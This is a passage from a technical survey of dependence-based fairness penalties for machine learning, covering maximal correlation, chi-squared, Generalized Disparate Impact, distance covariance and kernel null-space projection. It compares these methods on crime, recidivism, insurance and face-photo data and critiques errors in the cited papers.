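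For categorical variables, both HGR and χ² can be computed from a matrix that Witsenhausen introduced in 1975, with entries P(y, s)/√(P(y)P(s)). If two equally large groups have acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, the entries are 0.6 and 0.4 in one row and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. The singular values are 1 and 0.2. The 1 comes from constant functions and appears for any pair of variables, so HGR is the second singular value, 0.2. The squared entries add up to 1.04, and subtracting 1 gives χ² = 0.04. χ² equals HGR² whenever either variable has only two values, because the matrix then has only one other singular value. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) penalised maximal correlation for categorical attributes and reported a smaller loss of accuracy than with HSIC or Pearson penalties on three data sets, but left continuous attributes to future work.

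For numeric variables, the bound can be loose. If Ŷ and S are jointly normal with correlation r, the correlations in the list are |r|, |r|², |r|³ and so on. Maximal correlation is therefore |r|, and

$$\chi^2=r^2+r^4+r^6+\dots=\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}.$$

At r = 0.1, HGR² is 0.0100 and χ² is 0.0101, so the two penalties are almost the same near independence. At r = 0.9 they are 0.81 and 4.26, and χ² grows without limit as r approaches 1. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) argues that a penalty on χ² may therefore rule out useful models. This matters most when a user wants only a mild reduction in a strong dependence.

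### Estimating it from a sample

Mary and colleagues estimate the densities from each mini-batch. They place a small normal curve on every data point, add up the curves, and evaluate the total on a grid to calculate χ². Every step is differentiable, so a neural network can train on the result. They set the width of the curves with Silverman's rule, a standard formula based on the sample size and the spread of the data.

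This smoothing weakens the dependence because, on average, it has the same effect as adding independent noise to both variables. If two normal variables have a correlation of 0.9, a smoothing width of 0.4 standard deviations (about what the rule gives for 200 points) lowers the correlation to 0.78 and χ² from 4.3 to 1.5.

Grari and colleagues replaced the density estimate with neural networks, in two ways. One method trains a network t to maximise

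$$E_{\text{joint}}[t]-E_{\text{indep}}\!\left[t+\tfrac14t^2\right],$$

where the second average pairs predictions with attribute values drawn from other people. The maximum over all functions is χ². The other method estimates HGR directly, using one network for g and one for h. It standardises their outputs within each batch and adjusts both networks to increase the correlation. In either case, training alternates between improving this estimate and changing the prediction model to reduce it.

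In tests on 500 artificial data points, the two-network method gave the highest estimates of HGR. Grari and colleagues took this as a sign of accuracy, reasoning that a limited set of functions can only underestimate the true maximum. But this is true only of the maximum within the sample, which can be far above the maximum in the population. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, fitted the two networks to noisy points on a circle and then applied the same transformations to new points from the same source, where the correlation was no longer high. They also found that the density method often underestimated HGR, as one would expect from smoothing.

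Grari's group later proved in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) that the network estimate is consistent, and applied the penalty to a learned representation instead of the final prediction. Consistency means that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimate is in a batch of a few hundred.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, use a variant called Soft-HGR, which doesn't require the transformations to be standardised and instead subtracts a term that stops them from growing. With one pair of transformations, its maximum is half of HGR², and with more pairs it approaches half of χ². The user can therefore add pairs to move from the largest association towards the sum. Lee and colleagues report that Soft-HGR ran about five times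 faster than the density method, whose computation grows with the number of data points times the number of grid cells.

### Results on crime data

Grari and colleagues compared the penalties on the Communities and Crime data, with the share of residents from one ethnic group as the sensitive attribute. They set the fairness weights so that all the penalised models had similar errors and averaged the test results over five random splits. The table gives their results for demographic parity. The last column shows generalised demographic parity, which they estimated by sorting the test communities into 50 groups by attribute value.

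| Penalty | Squared error | HGR, by networks | HGR, by densities | Binned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.353 |
| χ², by densities (Mary and colleagues) | 0.778 | 0.371 | 0.115 | 0.064 |
| χ², by a network | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.106 | 0.123 |
| HGR, by networks | 0.781 | 0.356 | 0.097 | 0.039 |
| Mutual information, by a network | 0.782 | 0.395 | 0.110 | 0.136 |

All the penalties greatly reduced the dependence but doubled the error. If the crime rates had a variance of 1, as these errors suggest, the share of variance the models explained fell from about 62% to about 22%. The HGR penalty produced the smallest binned gap, followed by Mary and colleagues' method. But each of the 50 groups contained only about eight communities, so some of the difference may be noise.

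The estimates of HGR are hard to trust. Estimates for the same model differ by a factor of three or more, as with 0.356 and 0.097. They also contradict the theory, because an HGR of 0.732 for the ordinary model requires χ² to be at least 0.54, but both of Grari and colleagues' estimates of χ² were below 0.36. A regulator who set a limit of 0.2 on maximal correlation would pass or fail every penalised model in the table depending on the estimator.

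Lee and colleagues got a similar result on these data when they penalised dependence conditional on the true outcome. Soft-HGR did no better than the density penalty when they measured unfairness by densities, but somewhat better when they measured it by mutual information.

The penalties can also reduce accuracy far more than necessary. In another test, Grari and colleagues predicted child poverty in about 74,000 US census tracts, with the share of women as the attribute. The ordinary model had an error of 0.274 and an HGR of 0.21. The penalties raised the error to between 0.526 and 0.541. An HGR of 0.21 means that the attribute explains at most 4.5% of the variance of the predictions, so for an optimal model, subtracting the average prediction at each attribute value would add only about 0.03 to the error. This would equalise the averages without guaranteeing full independence, but full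 independence is unlikely to require an increase eight times as large.

Grari and colleagues also tried equalised residuals, a criterion that requires the errors Ŷ − Y to be independent of S. A car insurer could then charge young drivers more if their claims are higher, as long as its errors do not vary with age. On the crime data this raised the squared error to about 0.58, a much smaller increase than under demographic parity. In a simulated insurance example with the dependence held at the same level, the error rose by 67% with the HGR penalty, 80% with the network version of χ² and 98% with Mary and colleagues' version.

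### Objections to the measure itself

*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023) argues that maximal correlation has problems that better estimators would not solve.

Maximal correlation is difficult to estimate from a finite sample. If everyone in the data has a different age, a function h can map each person's age to the prediction for that person. The sample correlation is then 1, even if predictions and age are independent. Every practical method prevents this by restricting the functions, so the estimate depends on a smoothing bandwidth or on the design and training of a network. These settings are difficult to interpret, and training a network from a different random start can change the estimate.

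Giuliani and colleagues also object that maximal correlation responds to differences in spread as well as in averages. They think a user may want to compare only averages if predictions vary more among older people because of some legitimate third factor. This is again the choice between demographic parity and parity in expectation.

Maximal correlation also does not measure the size of differences. Suppose age alone determines predicted salaries, which rise by 1,000 euros with each year of age. If a company changes the model so that they rise by only 10 euros a year, most people would say the disparity has shrunk, but HGR is still 1. As with full normalisation, a model at least cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking its predictions.

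### Generalized Disparate Impact

Giuliani and colleagues' alternative, Generalized Disparate Impact or GeDI, is based on an ordinary regression of the predictions on functions that the user chooses, usually powers of S:

$$\hat y_i\approx a_0+a_1s_i+a_2s_i^2+\dots+a_ks_i^k,\qquad \mathrm{GeDI}=|a_1|+\dots+|a_k|.$$

With k = 1, GeDI is the absolute slope of the fitted line. For a yes/no attribute, this is the gap between the two groups' averages, an established measure of disparate impact. In the three-point example, where Ŷ = S², GeDI is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. Unlike HGR alone, the fitted curve also shows which ages have lower average predictions. A user can limit each coefficient separately, for example to let insurance prices rise in a straight line with age but not follow any other pattern.

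Adding the coefficients is a problem because they have different units. Recording age in decades instead of years makes a₁ ten times as large and a₂ a hundred times. *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations*, Giuliani's 2025 doctoral thesis, replaces the sum with the standard deviation of the fitted values divided by the standard deviation of S. The square of this ratio, multiplied by the variance of S, is the variance of the predictions that a polynomial in S explains. Li and colleagues' partially normalised penalty measures the same thing with a kernel instead of a polynomial, so the two penalties are almost the same, although the work behind them started from different objections.

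The change seems to have mattered in practice. The 2023 experiments on Communities and Crime used the share of Black residents as the attribute, with k = 5 and a target GeDI of 0.20 on a scale relative to the original data. A penalised neural network reached 0.21 on its training data but 0.98 on new communities, where the share of variance it explained fell from 58% to 45%. The experiments with the revised definition used the share of white residents as the attribute and a target of 0.017. A penalised network reached 0.018 in training and 0.021 on new communities, down from 0.084 without a penalty, but the variance explained fell further, from 52% to 25%.

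Giuliani and colleagues also conclude from the 2023 results that ordinary models add discrimination to what is already in the data, with GeDI values up to four times those of the original labels. This is probably an artefact. One of these models, a random forest trained on the Adult data, reproduced nearly all its training labels, so its relative GeDI in training should have been 1, but they report 3.40. They probably divided values for k = 5 by the data's value for k = 1, which they had used to set the target.

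### Polynomials instead of networks

Giuliani and Lombardi have since applied the same idea to maximal correlation itself. They restrict g and h to polynomials whose degrees the user chooses, and look for the pair with the highest correlation. Raising a degree never lowers this maximum, and in their three benchmark data sets it hardly increased beyond degree 3. The method gives the same answer every time, and the coefficients show the kind of pattern it found.

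They solve the problem with an iterative optimiser, but with degree 5 on both sides the answer is the largest singular value of a normalised 5 × 5 covariance matrix, which standard software computes directly. This matrix is the finite version of the operator V from earlier. A faster variant transforms only one of the two variables at a time, so it misses patterns such as a circle, where neither variable is a function of the other.

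They trained networks on the crime data to keep the maximal correlation between predictions and the share of white residents below 0.30. On new communities it was 0.37 with polynomials, 0.36 with the faster variant and 0.46 with Grari and colleagues' networks, each measured by its own estimator. All three penalised models explained 27–28% of the variance, compared with 52% for the ordinary model. The polynomial methods therefore did not reduce the loss of accuracy, but they trained faster, taking 39 seconds with polynomials and 12 with the faster variant, compared with 60 for Grari and colleagues' networks. Giuliani's thesis also sorts communities into two groups by race and reports that the gap in average predictions fell from 0.26 to 0.08 under every version of the penalty.

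This work answers the objections about randomness and interpretability, and partly the one about meaning, since a user who cares only about averages can leave the predictions untransformed. The measure still ignores the size of differences, but the thesis shows that this is easy to put back. If HGR and the revised GeDI use the same transformations of both variables, GeDI equals HGR times the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of S. (The thesis prints this ratio upside down.)

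Researchers still use the unrestricted definition. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) measures unfairness by maximal correlation over all measurable functions, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes a neural HGR penalty among its baselines. Kong and colleagues chose a different measure because they know of no accurate way to estimate HGR for continuous attributes. Polynomials do not remove this difficulty. In one of Giuliani and Lombardi's tests, where one variable was the sine of the square of the other, polynomials of degree 5 missed much of the dependence. A low value therefore rules out only dependence that the chosen polynomials can capture.

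## Distance covariance in insurance pricing and recidivism prediction

Most of the penalties so far have a setting that is hard to choose, such as a kernel width, a smoothing bandwidth or a polynomial degree. Distance covariance, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced in 2007, has no such setting because it works with plain distances between data points. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, use it as a fairness penalty for predicting motor insurance claims and reoffending. (They are a different team from the one that proposed Soft-HGR.)

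### Two definitions

Pick two people at random, with predictions Ŷ and Ŷ′ and attributes S and S′. The squared distance covariance is

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2 = E\big[|\hat Y-\hat Y'|\,|S-S'|\big] + E|\hat Y-\hat Y'|\;E|S-S'| - 2E\big[a(\hat Y)\,b(S)\big],$$

where a(Ŷ) is the average distance from one person's prediction to everyone else's, and b(S) is the same for the attribute. It is large when people who are far apart in age also tend to have predictions that are far apart. In the three-point example, where S is −1, 0 or 1 and Ŷ = S², the terms are 4/9, 32/81 and −20/27, which add up to 8/81, or about 0.099.

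The other definition uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of Ŷ is φ(t) = E[exp(itŶ)], the average height of a wave of frequency t over the distribution of Ŷ. Two variables are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function is the product of the individual ones at every pair of frequencies. For single numbers, distance covariance adds up the squared differences:

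$$\mathrm{dCov}^2=\frac{1}{\pi^2}\iint \frac{\big|\varphi_{\hat Y,S}(t,u)-\varphi_{\hat Y}(t)\,\varphi_S(u)\big|^2}{t^2u^2}\,dt\,du.$$

The two definitions give the same number. Because the second gives every pair of frequencies a positive weight, distance covariance is zero only under independence. Slow patterns get more weight than fast ones, but the weights fall much more gradually than with a Gaussian kernel. In the earlier example of predictions that rise and fall with age, distance covariance is 9 times smaller for the 20-year wave than for the 60-year one, while HSIC is about 80 times smaller.

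### HSIC with a distance-based kernel

The formulas look so much like HSIC that statisticians suspected a connection, but the weights 1/(t²u²) have an infinite integral, so the standard theorem that turns such weights into kernels does not apply. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, solved the problem with a kernel that depends on where two values lie as well as on the gap between them:

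$$m(a,b)=\tfrac12\big(|a-z_0|+|b-z_0|-|a-b|\big).$$

The reference point z₀ can be any fixed value. If it is 0, the similarity of two positive numbers is the smaller of the two, and the similarity of a positive and a negative number is 0.

The proof is short. Let M be the matrix of these similarities, d the column of its diagonal entries, and D the matrix of distances. The definition of m gives D = d1ᵀ + 1dᵀ − 2M. Centring removes the first two terms because H1 = 0, so HDH = −2HMH. The same holds for the attribute, and multiplying the two factors of −2 gives

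$$\mathrm{dCov}^2 = 4\,\mathrm{HSIC}.$$

In the three-point example, HSIC with this kernel is 2/81, a quarter of 8/81.

Results about HSIC therefore also apply to distance covariance. For instance, replacing HLH with −½HDH, where D is the matrix of distances between attribute values, gives the closed-form ridge solution of Pérez-Suay and colleagues with no kernel width to choose. The kernel on the predictions stays linear, so, as before, this version enforces only parity in expectation.

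The equivalence also works in reverse, since every kernel defines a kind of distance. For the Gaussian kernel, this distance is 2 − 2exp(−(a−b)²/2σ²), which levels off at 2 as the gap between a and b grows. With a width σ of 5 years, an age gap of 20 years counts almost as much as one of 60. Ordinary distance keeps growing with the gap, so distance covariance responds strongly to broad trends but also to a few extreme values.

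Distance covariance has no bandwidth, but using it still means choosing a kernel. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that raising the distances to any power between 0 and 2 gives a valid kernel, and that powers other than 1 can give more sensitive tests of independence. At a power of 2, the kernel becomes linear and the measure detects only ordinary covariance.

### Units, cost and bias

Distance covariance depends on units, so recording age in months instead of years multiplies the penalty by 12. This is harmless with one attribute, because dividing the fairness weight η by 12 cancels it, but it becomes a problem when several attributes share a penalty.

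Computing the distance covariance penalty on n samples takes on the order of n² operations, which Lee and colleagues contrast with n³ for FairCOCCO. The difference comes from avoiding matrix inverses, so plain HSIC also takes on the order of n² operations.

The simpler of the two common estimators is the HSIC estimator with distances in place of similarities, and it has the same upward bias. For independent variables in a batch of n, its average is (n − 1)/n² times the product of the two mean distances. For two independent normal variables of variance 1, the average is 0.005 in a batch of 256, which is the true value for a correlation of about 0.12. In a batch of 64, the average corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

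This bias affects training because it grows with the mean distance between predictions. Minimising the penalty therefore pulls all predictions slightly closer together, even if they are independent of S. Lee and colleagues use an unbiased estimator, which sets the diagonals of the centred matrices to zero, divides by n − 2 instead of n when averaging rows and columns, and divides the final sum by n(n − 3). Its average is zero under independence, so it is sometimes slightly negative, but they found that this did not harm training.

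### Several attributes as one vector

Lee and colleagues propose concatenated distance covariance to detect fairness gerrymandering, which is discrimination against combinations of attributes. The method puts each person's sensitive attributes into one vector, as FairCOCCO does, and measures the Euclidean distances between these vectors. A categorical attribute such as ethnicity is encoded as a list of zeros with a 1 marking the person's category.

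The penalty on the concatenated attributes detects combinations only because the straight-line distance between two people is shorter than the sum of their distances on each attribute. If the distances added up, the penalty would equal the sum of the separate penalties. In a simulation of 1,000 people with two independent numeric attributes, the outcome was the sign of the attributes' product. The distance covariance with the outcome was 0.0003 for one attribute, −0.0005 for the other, and 0.047 for the two concatenated.

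This penalty assumes that a distance across different attributes is meaningful, so the units matter. Suppose applicants are men and women aged 30 or 60, with all four combinations equally common, and sex is recorded as 0 or 1. The table gives the exact penalty for three lenders, first with age in years and then with age rescaled so that 18 to 96 maps to 0 to 1.

| Who gets a loan | Age in years | Age rescaled |
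|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 60 | 7.38 | 0.057 |
| All women | 0.127 | 0.211 |
| Men aged 30 and women aged 60 | 0.123 | 0.039 |

When age is measured in years, complete discrimination by age counts 58 times as much as complete discrimination by sex. When age is rescaled to a range of 1, it counts less than a third as much. Lee and colleagues rescale age this way, so an 18-year-old and a 96-year-old are only 1 apart, while two people of different ethnicity are 1.41 apart. Age therefore gets the least weight, and a user who cares most about age should give it a wider range.

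### Joint distance covariance

Their other penalty, joint distance covariance, comes from work by Chakraborty and Zhang in 2019. It measures whether all the variables are independent of one another. For a prediction and two attributes, it is

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(\hat Y,S_1)+\mathrm{dCov}^2(\hat Y,S_2)+\mathrm{dCov}^2(S_1,S_2)+\mathrm{dCov}^2(\hat Y,S_1,S_2),$$

where the last term measures dependence that appears only when all three are considered together. The third term measures how the attributes depend on each other, which no change to the model can alter.

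The penalty can reach zero only if the attributes are independent of one another. When they are related, its minimum is still where the prediction is independent of all the attributes together, because every term that contains Ŷ is then zero and only a constant remains. Lee and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that related attributes make the penalty unsuitable for large fairness weights because it contains terms that involve the prediction and that training cannot remove. The constant makes the penalty's value harder to interpret, however, and the extra terms add noise in small samples.

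The sign of the centred distances also matters, because replacing them with their negatives leaves the product unchanged for two variables but flips its sign for three. For the lender who approves men aged 30 and women aged 60, the three-way term should be 0.048 with age rescaled. The formula as printed gives −0.048, so training with it would reward the discrimination that the term is supposed to prevent. Using the negatives of the centred distances corrects this.

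### Choosing the fairness weight

Since the size of the penalty depends on units, a given value of η means little by itself. Lee and colleagues choose it by comparing the distributions of predictions in different subgroups, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS}=\sum_s \pi_s \sum_y P(y\mid s)\,\ln\frac{P(y\mid s)}{P(y)}.$$

Here πₛ is the share of people in subgroup s, P(y | s) is the distribution of predictions in that subgroup, and P(y) is the overall distribution. The result is zero if every subgroup has the same distribution. It equals the mutual information between prediction and subgroup, which Kamishima and colleagues used as their penalty in 2012.

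They first set aside 20% of the data for testing and tune the network's design on the rest without a penalty. They then train on 70% of the remaining data with a range of penalty weights η, and plot the divergence against the prediction error on the other 30%. They suggest starting with values of η near the ratio of the ordinary model's loss to its penalty. The user picks a point on the curve, for example where increasing η further barely reduces the divergence. Finally, they retune the network with the chosen weight and test it once.

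They considered picking the smallest η that passes a test of independence. But in a large sample, even a trivial dependence fails such a test, so the penalty would be stronger than necessary. They also rejected a measure based only on subgroup averages, since it would miss differences in spread.

The divergence requires subgroups, so a numeric attribute such as age must be binned to choose η. Training still uses exact ages, but the choice of η ignores differences within a bin.

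### Predicting reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it was more likely to rate African American defendants as high risk than white defendants. Lee and colleagues used ProPublica's data, with about 5,000 training records, to train their own neural networks to predict whether a person reoffended within two years. The protected attributes were sex, ethnicity in four categories, and age. All three were also inputs, alongside the number of previous offences and whether the charge was a felony. They note that one might not want to protect age in this setting, but they include it to show that the method can handle a numeric attribute.

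To compute the divergence, they split age into three bins: up to 27, 28 to 37, and 38 or older. They chose η = 25 for the concatenated penalty and η = 10 for the joint one, which gave similar divergences on the validation data. The table shows the test results for this task and the insurance task described below. The last row for each task gives the share of variance in predictions that lies between subgroup averages.

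| Task and measure | No penalty | Concatenated | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending: accuracy | 66.3% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Reoffending: squared error of the probability | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Reoffending: divergence | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Reoffending: variance between subgroups | 25% | 9% | 10% |
| Insurance: Poisson deviance | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.554 |
| Insurance: divergence | 0.0282 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
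| Insurance: variance between subgroups | 8.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Both penalties removed about five sixths of the divergence. They raised the squared error only slightly, but the ordinary network was not very accurate to begin with. Giving everyone a probability of 50% would produce a squared error of 0.25, and the concatenated penalty eliminated about 30% of the network's advantage over that guess, while the joint penalty eliminated about 25%. Statistical tests still clearly rejected independence for both models.

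The joint penalty did slightly better here. On the validation data, its divergence rose again, from 0.0191 to 0.0196, when η went from 40 to 80. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the dependence between age and ethnicity. But the rise was small and the variance between subgroups kept falling, so this is weak evidence of instability.

Without a penalty, predicted risk fell steeply with age, especially for African American men. The penalties flattened this decline at most ages but left disparities among the youngest and oldest people. Only 71 people in the training data were over 65, so unfair predictions for this group have little effect on a penalty averaged over pairs of people.

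One remedy they tried was to duplicate training records until each combination of exact age, sex and ethnicity in the data had at least 30. With the concatenated penalty, this evened out the curves further, but the squared error on the validation data rose from 0.218 to 0.233, which erased about half of the network's advantage over predicting 50% for everyone. Duplication also treats each year of age as a separate category and cannot help at ages missing from the training data.

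### Pricing motor insurance

The insurance data contain 100,000 policies from 2009 and 2010. Lee and colleagues trained networks to predict the number of claims for damage to other people's property, allowing for how long each policy had been in force. They protected gender and region; region has ten categories and can stand in for race or income. The driver's age was an unprotected input, so this experiment does not test protection of numeric attributes.

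In the European Union, insurers may not use gender as an input when setting prices. A dependence penalty is compatible with this rule because it needs each person's gender only during training, and the trained network takes neither gender nor region as an input. But the rule also prevents the network from using gender to cancel what other inputs reveal about it. In the earlier linear example, this cancellation made the model both fairer and more accurate.

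Both penalties reduced the divergence by about 94%. The Poisson deviance, a standard measure of error for counts, rose by 0.8% with the concatenated penalty and by 1.6% with the joint one. The concatenated penalty also gave more accurate predictions at similar levels of divergence on the validation data.

The joint penalty did worse on the insurance data, where gender and region are almost independent, and better on the reoffending data, where the attributes are related. The theory behind the two penalties would suggest the opposite. The final networks also differed in size because each was tuned separately, so small differences between the penalties may have other causes.

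Men had more claims than women in every region, so under parity women would partly pay for men's accidents. A penalised network may also get the total number of claims wrong, and an insurer needs an accurate total to cover its costs. Lee and colleagues recommend a correction after training. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor would be enough to match the total, and it would leave independence intact.

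### A conditional version for equalised odds

Less than a year earlier, *Bridging Fairness Gaps* (Huang and Liu, 2024) used distance covariance to train classifiers. It uses the biased estimator and also offers a conditional version for equalised odds. For each value of the true outcome Y, the conditional version calculates the distance covariance between prediction and attribute among people with similar outcomes, then takes a weighted average over all outcomes. Because it squares differences at each outcome before averaging, disparities in opposite directions cannot cancel, whereas they could in the conditional operator behind FairCOCCO.

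This version uses a Gaussian kernel to measure how similar outcomes are, so it does need a bandwidth, which Huang and Liu set with Silverman's rule. To simplify the computation, they also weight each outcome by the fourth power of its density. As a result, disparities among people with less common outcomes count for much less, whereas equalised odds treats each outcome group as equally important. For example, if a quarter of people have high incomes, a disparity among them counts about 3⁵ = 243 times less than an equally large one among everyone else. Four of the factors of 3 come from the weights and the fifth from the smaller number of people.

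Their matrix formula for fast computation also contains an error. The conditional measure has three terms, like the first definition above. The third should be subtracted twice, but the printed formula adds it once. A penalty computed that way stays positive even under conditional independence and would push all predictions closer together.

They set the fairness weight η automatically, raising it after each pass through the data in proportion to the current penalty. Because the biased estimator is never negative, η never falls, and its final value depends on its starting value and the length of training. They still had to try starting values between 0.5 and 20 to trace the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

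Huang and Liu tested the penalties on two sets of income records and two sets of face photographs. The table gives some of the photograph results, with accuracy in percent followed by the equalised odds gap in percentage points. The gap is the difference between groups in the rate of correct predictions, averaged over the true outcomes.

| Prediction and attribute | No penalty | Maximal correlation | Distance covariance | Conditional version |
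|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive", by gender | 82.2 / 20.5 | 80.4 / 1.2 | 80.6 / 0.6 | 80.3 / 0.3 |
| "Attractive", by gender and youth | 82.1 / 24.4 | 78.3 / 9.6 | 77.5 / 8.1 | 77.7 / 7.8 |
| Age group, by race | 82.2 / 14.7 | 80.5 / 9.6 | 78.1 / 1.3 | 79.8 / 1.2 |

The conditional version had the smallest gap in each of these tasks and lost between 2 and 4.5 points of accuracy. Its lead over the maximal-correlation penalty of Mary and colleagues was large for race but small elsewhere. The unconditional penalty targets demographic parity but did not come close to achieving it. In the first task, the gap in predicted rates between men and women fell from 39.7 points to 24.1, about the same as with the conditional version. A larger fairness weight should have reduced the gap further.

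Both penalties took little time to compute. On the larger set of photographs, training took 45 minutes without a penalty, 46 with distance covariance and 55 with the conditional version. All the protected attributes were categorical, and Huang and Liu leave regression and numeric attributes to future work. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues compare distance covariance with a Gaussian HSIC penalty, which takes about as much computation and differs only in its kernel. It is therefore unclear whether plain distances improve the trade-off or only save the user from choosing a kernel width.

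## Removing the dependence by projection

A penalty with a finite fairness weight η leaves some dependence on S in the predictions. As η goes to infinity, the penalty becomes a constraint that allows only functions with no measured dependence on S. Several methods impose this constraint directly, so the user doesn't have to choose η. With a continuous attribute, however, the constraint can remove everything useful from the model.

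### The limit of an infinite weight

With a linear kernel on the predictions, the HSIC estimate is fᵀHLHf/n². HLH has no negative eigenvalues, so the estimate is zero only if HLHf = 0. For the whole population, this means the cross-covariance operator sends f to zero, and f(X) has zero covariance with every function in the space of the attribute's kernel. The functions f that satisfy this condition form a subspace, the operator's null space, because their sums and multiples also satisfy it. Training with squared loss and a negligible ridge weight then projects the outcomes onto this subspace by picking the predictions in it that are closest to the outcomes.

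Wei and colleagues prove that, if S has finitely many values and the features of the attribute's kernel at those values are linearly independent, the null space contains exactly the functions that satisfy parity in expectation. Their method searches this space for the best function. Projecting a trained model's weights onto the space also produces a fair model, but usually a less accurate one. In the earlier linear example with inputs X and S, the ordinary model is X. Projecting its weights to remove the covariance with S gives 0.61X − 0.49S, whose mean squared distance from X is 0.83. The best fair model, X − 0.8S, has a mean squared distance of 0.80.

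They also derive how much error a partial correction adds. The extra squared error grows with the square of the share of the gap removed, so halving every group's gap adds only a quarter as much as full parity in expectation would.

The constraint can be built into the kernel on the inputs. Write L = ZZᵀ, where each column of Z contains the values of one function of S, and let A = HZ. As η grows, the covariance of Li and colleagues' modified prior approaches

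$$K_\infty = K - KA\,(A^\top K A)^{-1}A^\top K,$$

after dropping any redundant columns of A. Each remaining column takes away one dimension from the space of possible predictions.

### Why the exact constraint collapses

Take the three people with S equal to −1, 0 and 1 again, and let K be the identity matrix. With a linear kernel on S and with a Gaussian one, the limits are

$$K_\infty^{\text{linear}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.5\\0&1&0\\0.5&0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_\infty^{\text{Gaussian}}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

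The linear kernel forces the people at −1 and 1 to have the same prediction, but the person in the middle can have a different one. The Gaussian kernel forces all three predictions to be equal.

The same happens in a sample of any size. If all n values of S are distinct, every eigenvalue of the Gaussian similarity matrix L is positive. Since fᵀHLHf = (Hf)ᵀL(Hf), the penalty is zero only if Hf = 0, meaning all the predictions are the same. This holds for any inputs and any kernel width.

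The population constraint is much milder, since it only requires the average prediction to be the same at every age. But when each exact age occurs only once in the sample, the average at that age is one person's prediction.

The collapse does not occur when S sorts people into q groups and the kernel is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. The constraint then requires each group's average prediction to equal the overall average. If this holds for all groups but one, it also holds for the last, so there are only q − 1 conditions. With 1,000 people in two groups, the predictions keep 999 of their 1,000 dimensions.

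For a continuous attribute, one way to avoid the collapse is to keep η finite, which suppresses broad trends in S strongly and rapid fluctuations only weakly. Another is to use a kernel on S with few features. A polynomial kernel of degree 3 requires zero covariance with S, S² and S³, which is equivalent to a Generalized Disparate Impact of zero with k = 3. Wei and colleagues suggest degree q − 1 for an attribute with q values, but with n distinct values this would cause the collapse again. A third option is to remove only a few directions chosen from the data.

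Rounding the sensitive attribute also limits the number of conditions. If a survey records age in whole years from 0 to 95, even a Gaussian kernel imposes at most 95 conditions, however many people take part.

### Projecting the kernel matrix

Störck and colleagues remove one direction at a time. Their method extends iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 for linear models and for the embeddings of neural networks. Let s be the vector of attribute values. Each iteration has two steps:

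1. Fit a kernel ridge regression that predicts the attribute from the inputs. Its weights are u = (K + ρI)⁻¹s, where ρ is a separate ridge weight.
2. Remove the fitted function from the kernel matrix:

$$K_1 = K - \frac{K u\,u^\top K}{u^\top K u}.$$

The next iteration starts from K₁, and the user chooses the number of iterations. (One line of the published proof omits the inverse of uᵀKu, but the algorithm includes it.) A new person's similarities to the training points go through the same transformation, which does not require that person's S.

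The formula comes from representing each person in the training data by a vector gᵢ, chosen so that the inner products of these vectors are the entries of K. The vectors have at most n entries, even if the kernel has infinitely many features. The regression on them gives a direction w, and the projection removes the component of every gᵢ along w. The inner products of the projected vectors form K₁, so K₁ is a valid kernel matrix and any kernel method can use it.

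This formula has the same form as K∞, with u in place of A. Every prediction vector possible under K₁ satisfies uᵀf = 0. If ρ is very large, u is nearly proportional to s, and for a centred attribute the condition becomes zero covariance between f and S. One iteration then gives the same result as an infinite HSIC weight with a linear kernel on S, and a second iteration removes nothing more.

With a small ρ, the method can remove more than necessary. In the linear example with inputs X and S, the regression predicts S perfectly from S itself. The first iteration therefore deletes S from the inputs and leaves X, which has a correlation of 0.89 with S. The second deletes X, leaving the model with no inputs. With a large ρ, a single iteration leaves X − 0.8S, the best fair prediction.

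Störck and colleagues varied ρ on the crime data with three and five iterations and found that larger values changed the predictions' accuracy more. They recommend keeping ρ small and using the number of iterations to control the strength. This gives finer control, but the example suggests it can also waste useful information.

The method handles nonlinear relationships in the inputs but not in the attribute. Suppose an input U is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and S = U². U and S are uncorrelated, so a linear projection leaves U unchanged, and a nonlinear model trained afterwards can compute S exactly. The kernel version removes this information. But if S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the input is S², the kernel regression cannot predict S any better than S's average does, so the method removes nothing and the predictions can still depend entirely on S². The method accepts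 several attributes at once, so a user could fix this by adding S² as a second attribute.

### Support vector regression and the results

A valid kernel matrix allows support vector regression, which ignores errors below a small tolerance and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size instead of their square. Störck and colleagues combined the projection with this method and with kernel ridge regression. They tuned both methods for accuracy without any fairness requirement, then kept those settings while varying the number of iterations. They measured accuracy by mean absolute error in five-fold cross-validation on the crime, income and commuting data described earlier.

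On the crime data, the support vector version was slightly better than its rivals when fairness was enforced weakly, especially on generalised demographic parity. Under strong enforcement, Mary and colleagues' neural network and the HSIC penalty both reached lower maximal correlations. The support vector version's lead over the HSIC penalty on the income data probably comes from support vector regression rather than the projection, because the penalty gave better trade-offs when both approaches used ridge regression.

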